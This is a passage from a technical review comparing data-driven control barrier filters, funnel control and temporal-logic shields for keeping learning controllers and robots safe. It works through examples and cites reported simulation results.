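If the networks miss each condition by at most ε, the filter has to relax its test to Q ≤ ε(1 + β)/(1 − β) so that the expert's action still passes. Any action that passes leads to a state in the enlarged set, defined by q ≤ 2ε/(1 − β), so the system stays in that set. To keep the enlarged set away from obstacles, the designer tightens the original constraints by a margin of 2ε/(1 − β). With ε = 0.083 and β = 0.1, as in the paper's simulation, the margin is 0.18. Raising β to 0.9 would increase it to 1.66, which is larger than many safe sets.

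The theorem requires ε to hold at every state and action. He and colleagues checked it at the training samples and used Hoeffding's inequality to extend it to the whole region "with high confidence". That inequality only limits the share of states where the conditions fail, so the result again covers most states rather than all, and there is no Lipschitz constant here to extend it to the rest.

A second method uses reinforcement learning and needs no expert. Here, Q(x,u) is the worst constraint value the system will meet if it takes action u now and the safest possible actions afterwards. The learned function has no guarantee, because its errors can grow without limit, but it gave a larger safe set, so He and colleagues used it in their main test, in which a simulated vehicle with four state variables steers around four obstacles. They trained the function on a million random transitions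 and compared the resulting filter with one that used a fitted neural network model. The table gives the share of safe runs from 141 starting states that both filters classified as safe.

| Controller | No filter | Filter with fitted model | State-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field, ignoring obstacles | 58.2% | 79.4% | 100% |
| Potential field, avoiding obstacles | 81.6% | 80.9% | 100% |
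| DDPG, no safety penalty | 70.9% | 79.4% | 96.5% |
| DDPG, safety penalty | 82.3% | 89.4% | 100% |

Both filters would have scored 100% throughout if their certificates had been valid. The state-action filter came close, failing in five runs, all with the same controller. It took under 3 ms per step, while model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model, scored 100% but took 33 ms per step. The filter with a fitted model had two learned parts whose errors could add up, which He and colleagues consider the likely reason for its failures.

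The training data came from random states and actions, many of them unsafe. He et al. accept that safety violations are inevitable while collecting such data and suggest using a simulator. A simulator is a model, so using one for a real robot moves the modelling to an earlier stage.

### Feedback that needs no data

Funnel control keeps a measured output within a set distance ψ of a reference, where ψ can change over time. It does so without data or a model, by pushing back harder as the error approaches the limit. Lanza, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *A model-free approach to control barrier functions using funnel control*, connect it to barrier functions. With e for the error, their barrier function and the allowed actions are

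b = ½(ψ² − ‖e‖²), u = −ke/b

for any k in a range that the designer picks. Suppose a car has to stay within 2 m/s of a reference speed, and k = 1. When it is 1 m/s too fast, the action is −0.67 m/s². At 1.9 m/s it is −9.7, and at 1.99 it is −100. If the brakes are weak, the error grows a little further, and the controller brakes harder until it stops growing.

The proof assumes that the action pushes the output in a known general direction (formally, the matrix multiplying the action is positive definite), that the unmeasured part of the state stays bounded, and that the actuators have no limits. The actions stay finite, but how large they become depends on the unknown dynamics, so a designer cannot tell whether the real actuators are strong enough without the kind of information a model would supply.

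The filter is also less flexible than an ordinary barrier filter because it can choose only k, so the action always points from the current output straight back to the reference. In a simulation of a vessel in waves, choosing k still cut the mean squared difference from a desired action by 84% compared with a standard funnel controller. The desired action came from the known part of the vessel's equations. The direction assumption held only while the heading stayed within 90° of a fixed axis, so the reference and funnel had to keep it in that range.

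This version requires relative degree 1. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* extends it by combining the error with its derivatives. For relative degree 2, it defines

β₁ = e/ψ₁, β₂ = ė/ψ₂ + β₁/(1 − ‖β₁‖²)

and uses b = ½(1 − ‖β₂‖²) as the barrier function. The action appears in the first derivative of b, so no chain of conditions is needed. The price is a smaller usable region. For a single output and a constant ψ₁, keeping |β₂| below 1 forces the error to shrink whenever it exceeds 62% of ψ₁, whatever ψ₂ is. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated robot arm with seven joints.

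### What takes the place of a model

These methods do not rely on a fitted equation for the dynamics, but each needs information that an engineer would normally get from such an equation. A Lipschitz constant for the barrier conditions limits how fast the dynamics can vary, and Salamati and colleagues' formula for it uses bounds on the dynamics and their derivatives. The scenario approach also requires starting the system in random states, including unsafe ones.

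The consistency approach depends on an assumed polynomial degree and noise bound. With those fixed, the systems that fit the data form a set of models, much like the parameter sets in robust adaptive barrier functions. Calling the approach "model-free" is therefore inaccurate, although it avoids the error of treating one estimate as the truth. As with adaptive barrier functions, its assumptions are easiest to defend for a machine whose equations are known except for their constants. Otherwise, the noise bound must also cover any dynamics the polynomial can't represent.

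Funnel control fits the name best because it needs only structural facts about the system. But it only keeps the system within a region around a reference, and it assumes the actuators have no limits.

Salamati et al. and He et al. compute their certificates once, before the system operates, and the single-trajectory methods start from a finished recording. Funnel control has nothing to update. Updating a scenario certificate during operation would be awkward, because a robot visits states in sequence and so cannot supply independent random samples.

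The consistency approach is better suited to adaptation. As in set membership identification, new measurements only shrink the set of possible systems, so the old certificate stays valid while a computer calculates a less conservative one. This requires the dynamics to stay fixed, but a hard limit on the noise can reveal when they change. On the road that first climbed and then descended, where the GP became overconfident, a noise limit of 0.1 m/s² would leave no constant offset that fits the measurements from both the climb and the descent. The set of possible systems would be empty, and the program could raise an alarm.

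## Barrier filters and temporal-logic shields compared

A temporal-logic shield computes its safe region instead of taking it from the designer. It can enforce rules about the order and timing of events, which a barrier function h(x) cannot express on its own. But it needs a finite model of the system, and new data can require repeating the whole computation.

### Building a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. A learning agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. Building its shield takes five steps:

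1. Write a finite model of the environment, known as an abstraction. For the tank, it lists how the water level can change in one second under each valve setting. It needs no probabilities, but it must include every change that can really happen.
2. Translate the rule into a safety automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states that reads each event and moves to an error state if the event breaks the rule. For the tank, the automaton keeps track of how long the valve has held its setting.
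3. Combine the two models into a product, in which each state pairs a state of the abstraction with a state of the automaton. The tank's product has 602 states.
4. Treat the product as a game. At each step the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the automaton reaches its error state.
5. Find the winning region, which contains the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever. In each state, the shield allows the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

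To find the winning region, a program starts with every state except the error states. It then removes any state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes.

The tank's shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the water runs low, the shield holds the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it stops inflow for three seconds. Neither number appears in the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards.

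Most of these parts have a counterpart in a barrier filter. The differential equation and its error bound correspond to the abstraction, and the tightened constraint corresponds to the list of allowed actions. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, the barrier filter finds the nearest safe one, while the shield substitutes a fixed safe action or, if the agent ranks its choices, the highest-ranked safe one. The agent can learn from a penalty or from the reward of the substituted action. Either way, according to Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield has to stay on after training.

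Barrier filters and shields differ mainly in where the safe region comes from. The designer of a barrier filter usually chooses h and has to show separately that it is valid. The designer of a shield specifies only which states are immediately bad, and solving the game also rules out the states from which the system can no longer avoid them. For example, a car may obey the headway rule but be unable to brake hard enough to keep obeying it. A filter with h = D − 1.8v treats such states as safe, whereas a game based on an accurate model would remove them.

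### Three rules for a robot

Consider three rules of increasing difficulty.

A single barrier function h, the distance to the obstacle minus 2 m, can express the rule "stay at least 2 m from an obstacle". If the robot's actions are accelerations, the filter needs either a high-order condition or an h that includes the stopping distance. A shield needs no memory for this rule beyond the physical state.

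Under the rule "never enter region B before visiting region A," whether the robot may be in B depends on where it has been, but h depends only on its current state. A single h can either forbid B permanently, which satisfies the rule but keeps the robot out even after it has visited A, or permit B, which leaves the rule unenforced. A shield's automaton needs only two states besides the error state to track this rule, one for before the visit to A and one for after.

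Enforcing the rule "after an alarm, leave the zone within 10 seconds" requires tracking whether an alarm has occurred and how long ago. With one-second steps, an automaton needs about a dozen states to do this. A shield can enforce the rule because the deadline ensures that any violation becomes certain after a finite time. The rule "eventually visit A" has no deadline, so no finite run can prove that the robot has broken it, which puts it outside the class of rules that Alshiekh and colleagues cover.

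The alarm rule also shows how a shield accounts for possible future events. Suppose the zone is a circle with a radius of 8 m and the robot's top speed is 0.5 m/s. The robot can cover 5 m in 10 seconds, so it cannot leave the zone in time if the alarm sounds when it is less than 3 m from the centre. In the game, the environment controls when the alarm sounds, so the shield always keeps the robot at least 3 m from the centre, even if no alarm ever sounds. The designer of a barrier filter would have to notice this problem and add another barrier function.

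### Giving a barrier filter memory

One solution is to keep the automaton and let its current state select the barrier functions. In *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, Li and Belta (2019) give an example with three circular regions, a, b and c, in which a robot must visit c before it enters a or b. Until it reaches c, two barrier functions keep it out of a and b. When it reaches c, the automaton changes state and the filter drops both constraints. The filter is still a quadratic program, so it does not need to divide the state space into cells.

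Each new barrier function must be non-negative when it takes effect. If a rule forbids region C after a visit to region A, and the two regions overlap, the robot may already be inside C when the constraint begins. Solving a game would reveal this problem in advance, but switching between barrier functions does not.

Rules that contain "or" are also difficult because the filter has to choose which alternative to protect. Li and Belta's printed formula selects the alternative that is furthest from being true. For the rule "be inside B or outside C", a robot inside both regions would move towards the edge of C with nothing to keep it in B, so it could leave B before leaving C and break the rule. Protecting the alternative that holds by the largest margin would avoid this.

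Jagtap and colleagues outline a similar extension of their GP method. It takes a rule given as a deterministic co-Büchi automaton, another kind of finite automaton, and splits it into a sequence of safety problems. It then finds a barrier function and controller for each problem and combines the resulting probability bounds.

The other solution is a barrier function b(x,t) that changes with time. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, use it for signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules about continuous signals with explicit time limits. In one example, a robot must come within 5 m of a point 10 m away at some time between 5 and 15 seconds. They use

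b(x,t) = 10 − t/3 − (distance to the point)

The states with b ≥ 0 form a circle around the point, and its radius shrinks from 10 m to 5 m over 15 seconds. A robot that stays inside the circle is close enough to the point by the deadline.

For the alarm rule, the robot must instead stay outside a circle that grows from the centre of the zone at 0.8 m/s and fills the zone after 10 seconds. For a robot that can move at 1 m/s, let b be its distance from the centre minus 0.8τ, where τ is the number of seconds since the alarm. *Event-Based Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis for Single and Multi-Robot Tasks* (2020) uses time-varying barrier functions for tasks that depend on events. Its method also gives the user feedback, before and during the run, on whether a robot with limited actions can complete the tasks.

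### What the extensions cost

Lindemann and Dimarogonas allow "and", "always", "eventually" and "until", but they don't allow tasks to be joined by "or" or temporal operators to be nested. This excludes "always return to the charger within 60 seconds", which puts "eventually" inside "always". Their proof also assumes a known model, no limit on the size of the actions, and at least as many independent actions as state variables. A car that controls only its acceleration does not qualify, because it has one action and two state variables, position and speed.

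Combining several tasks makes the filter more cautious. All of them hold when the smallest of the functions b₁, …, b_p is non-negative, but the minimum has kinks where its gradient does not exist. Lindemann and Dimarogonas therefore replace it with a smooth function that never exceeds it:

−ln(e^(−b₁) + … + e^(−b_p))

If all p functions are equal, the smooth version is lower than their minimum by ln p. With functions measured in metres, the difference is 0.69 m for two tasks and 2.3 m for ten. Multiplying the functions by a constant greater than 1 before combining them reduces this difference but makes the bends sharper.

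Tasks can also conflict if their barrier functions stay active for too long. Suppose a robot must be near one point by 15 seconds and near another, 141 m away, from 55 to 60 seconds. If the first barrier function remained active, no position would satisfy both tasks. Lindemann and Dimarogonas avoid this by dropping each function at the end of its time interval. Conflicts between robots are harder to remove this way. In *Control Barrier Functions for Multi-Agent Systems under Conflicting Local Signal Temporal Logic*, the same researchers consider robots whose separately assigned tasks may be impossible to satisfy together.

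For "or", the combined function is the maximum of its parts. It also has kinks, and its safe set can split into disconnected pieces. If one piece shrinks to nothing, a robot inside it has nowhere safe to go, even though the other piece still exists. *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2022) allows "or" within a fragment of STL, using a barrier function with kinks and a set of simple optimisation problems.

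Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, cover every STL formula by first computing a tube, a ball whose centre and radius change over time. Any path that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For two tasks with nested operators, their method took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, while mixed-integer programming and model predictive control took 46 to 101 seconds. The tube commits the robot to one way of satisfying the formula, so a filter based on it would block other valid routes. The proof shows that the tube never shrinks to nothing, but not that the robot can keep up with it. The paper leaves limits on the robot's actions to future work.

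Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use a barrier function measured in seconds, which suits an agent that needs time to explore. For a single target, it is

b = τ − (d + v_target τ)/(u_max − d_max)

where τ is the time left, d is the distance to the target and v_target is the target's top speed. The robot's top speed is u_max, and d_max is the largest disturbance. Suppose a charger is 30 m away and can move at 0.5 m/s. The robot can move at 2 m/s against a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s, and has 60 seconds to reach the charger. Then b = 60 − 60/1.5 = 20, so the robot can spend 20 seconds where it is before it has to set off. For several targets, the method chooses an order and includes the worst-case travel times between them. It handles nested operators, "or" and moving targets, but only for robots that command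 their velocity directly and have a known limit on the disturbance.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications*, instead restrict the formulas to tasks of reaching a region on time while avoiding others. They use a backup controller to construct the time-varying safe set during the run.

### The size of a finite model

To shield a continuous system, a designer usually divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as one state. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) does this with a regular rectangular grid whose cell size can differ between variables. With 20 cells per variable, two state variables give 400 cells, six give 64 million, and twelve give about 4 × 10¹⁵. The automaton multiplies these numbers.

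Making the cells larger is not always possible. Suppose a car can brake at 6 m/s² and the shield acts every 0.1 seconds, so one step of full braking reduces the speed by 0.6 m/s. If the speed cells are 1 m/s wide, a car near the top of a cell is still in that cell after braking. The abstraction must therefore allow braking to leave the car in the same cell. In the game, the environment can choose this outcome at every step, so the car may never slow to a lower cell. The game then rejects every state in which the car is closing in on the one ahead. Cells no wider than 0.6 m/s, or a longer time step, would avoid this.

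*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which cells that are too small make the state space intractably large and cells that are too large may leave no controller to find. It shows that a coarse grid is often enough after a suitable change of coordinates. For the headway rule, D − 1.8v would be a natural coordinate, because the rule's boundary would then lie along cell edges. In the original coordinates, cells 0.6 m/s wide turn the boundary into a staircase with steps of about 1.1 m.

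Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) also increase the size of the game if its states contain only positions. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, prove that a shield must store k positions, including the current one, to enforce a limit on the k-th derivative. A road with 100 positions therefore has up to 100 histories for a speed limit, 10,000 for an acceleration limit and one million for a jerk limit. Their most efficient algorithm starts with the speed limit and removes losing histories before adding the acceleration and jerk limits. In their experiments, it needed substantially less computation than the standard method, which stores one more position.

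A barrier filter does not need a grid while it runs, because its quadratic program has only one unknown per control input. But proving that h is valid over a whole region can still require computation that grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, as it did in the grid method of Zhao and colleagues.

### Changing the model during operation

When a barrier filter receives new data, it can use the updated mean and error bound for the next action. But the function h usually stays the same, which is a weakness if the data show that the original safe set was wrong. For example, if the car's brakes turn out to be too weak for h = D − 1.8v at high closing speeds, the filter still has no solution on the boundary at those speeds. A shield that solves its game again with the weaker brakes would remove such states and make the car brake earlier.

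Solving the game again can take many control periods. Suppose a system has 64 million cells and ten actions, and each action can lead to any of 64 neighbouring cells. The game then has about 4 × 10¹⁰ transitions, and checking each one once would take at least 4 seconds on the processor assumed earlier, or 400 control periods at 100 Hz.

Whether the old shield remains safe until the new one is ready depends on how the data change the model. If the data only rule out transitions, every old winning state is still winning, and the old shield is safe but too cautious. If the data reveal a transition that the old model excluded, the old shield may allow an unsafe action.

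Several methods build shields or similar controllers from learned models. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) constructs shields for unknown continuous systems, and *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses the safety game in environments without a given model. *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction* (2022) fits GPs to the dynamics and gives each transition between cells a range of probabilities. It then samples the system online to reduce the abstraction's error and increase the chance of completing the temporal-logic task.

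Some barrier methods also change their safe region as they learn. Jagtap and colleagues compute the barrier function from the GP model, so they can recompute it for a new model. Other filters define the safe region by predicting whether a backup controller could recover. If the prediction uses a learned model, the region changes as soon as the model does. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three methods of this kind within a common framework.

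Researchers often describe barrier filters as shields for continuous systems. The survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "safety filter" and "safety shield" interchangeably, and Yüksel and colleagues call their barrier method "shielded". The description fits how both operate, since each checks an action and changes it only if necessary. It is misleading about learning, because better data can correct a shield's safe region but leave an ordinary barrier filter's h unchanged. A closer continuous counterpart of a shield is a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the safe region by solving a game against the disturbance. Its computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

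### When the model is wrong

The table compares a barrier filter with a fixed h and a learned model to a shield of the kind Alshiekh and colleagues describe.

| | Barrier filter | Temporal-logic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The system stays in h ≥ 0 with probability at least 1 − δ | The system obeys the rule while the environment matches the abstraction |
| Main assumptions | h is valid, the error bound holds and a solution always exists | The abstraction includes every real transition, and the initial state is winning |
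| Sources of conservatism | A wide error bound, or a safe set smaller than necessary | Large cells, and worst-case choices that the real environment never makes |
| Effect of a small model error | h may fall slightly below zero | Often none, but one missing transition can void the guarantee |
| No allowed action | Possible, even with a correct model | Impossible while the abstraction is correct |

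The bound h ≥ −ε/α on a barrier filter's violation assumes that the error stays small along the whole trajectory, h is valid, and the brakes do not saturate.

In a shield, the size of a model error matters less than which transitions it affects. If water can enter the tank at 2.5 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 100.5 litres and overflow the tank. At 2.1 litres per second, the guarantee no longer applies either, but the level reaches only 99.3 litres. The tank does not overflow because the model leaves a margin by treating any level above 99 litres as a failure. Designers can create the same kind of margin on a grid by adding transitions to neighbouring cells, which makes the shield tolerate small errors but also makes it more conservative.

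Alshiekh and colleagues count behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. Once such behaviour occurs, the game enters a state from which the agent cannot lose, and the shield allows every action from then on. A practical version should instead raise an alarm and switch to a fallback controller, or restart the shield from the observed state if that state is still winning.

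### Recovery-based shielding with Gaussian processes

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, combine a shield's ability to look ahead with a model learned online. Their method needs no grid, but it also has no automaton, so its rules cover only which states are safe. The designer supplies a linear backup controller and a small invariant set, a region that the backup controller never leaves. GPs learn how each state variable changes in one step. Before each action, the shield does the following:

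1. It predicts the state after the proposed action.
2. It predicts the next steps under the backup controller, up to a horizon of N steps, and carries the uncertainty forward.
3. It draws an ellipsoid around each predicted mean, with a radius of z standard deviations.
4. It executes the proposed action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise, it executes the backup action.

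As the GPs improve, the shield can certify actions further from the invariant set without solving a game again. The prediction takes much less computation than random sampling. Goodall and Belardinelli quote a formula by which a sampling method would need about 460,000 simulated trajectories per check for a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, though their paper gives the number as 46,000.

The first theorem adds the failure probabilities of the individual steps. If the system starts in the invariant set and each step has a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴, then all 1,000 steps are safe with a probability of at least 90%. A second theorem connects this result to the GPs, assuming that their error bounds are correct and that the predicted distributions are close enough to Gaussian.

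The chosen z does not fully support the stated risk. For a risk of 10⁻⁴, the method uses z = 3.72, which is correct for one flat boundary at one moment. The check covers several boundaries and up to N future steps, and their risks add up. With four state variables, a Gaussian sample falls inside the ellipsoid only 99.2% of the time, not 99.99%. The implementation also uses inducing points, which can make the standard deviation too small. A larger z would cover the additional boundaries and steps but would not correct a GP that underestimates its uncertainty.

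Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every evaluation. The table gives average rewards for four tasks. Dynamic model predictive shielding also relies on a backup controller, but it had the exact dynamics and no noise. PPO-Lagrangian limits violations only on average, and the table gives its share of safe runs in brackets.

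| Task | GP shield | Dynamic model predictive shielding | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 171.0 (81%) |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 91.3 | 81.2 | 73.2 (88%) |
| Hardest obstacle course | 15.5 | 11.3 | 33.4 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 624 (0%) |

The GP shield earned the highest reward, or tied for it, among the fully safe methods on seven of the ten tasks, although some differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On the cart-pole, the agent lost most of its possible reward by staying safe.

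Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary safety violations early in training, before the GPs had reliable uncertainty estimates. The theorem does not cover this period, which is when a learning agent most needs protection.

The hopping robot, with eleven state variables and three actions, shows another limitation. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright but never used what it had learned. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small invariant set.

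They mention the barrier filter of Cheng and colleagues as related work but did not test it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) surveys and benchmarks three broader categories. Masking offers the agent only safe actions, replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one, and projection finds the nearest safe action. Shields use masking or replacement, while barrier filters use projection. A literature search found no experiment that tested a barrier filter and a temporal-logic shield on the same task. The cruise-control problem would suit such a test because both methods can express the headway rule and the problem has few state variables, which keeps the grid small.
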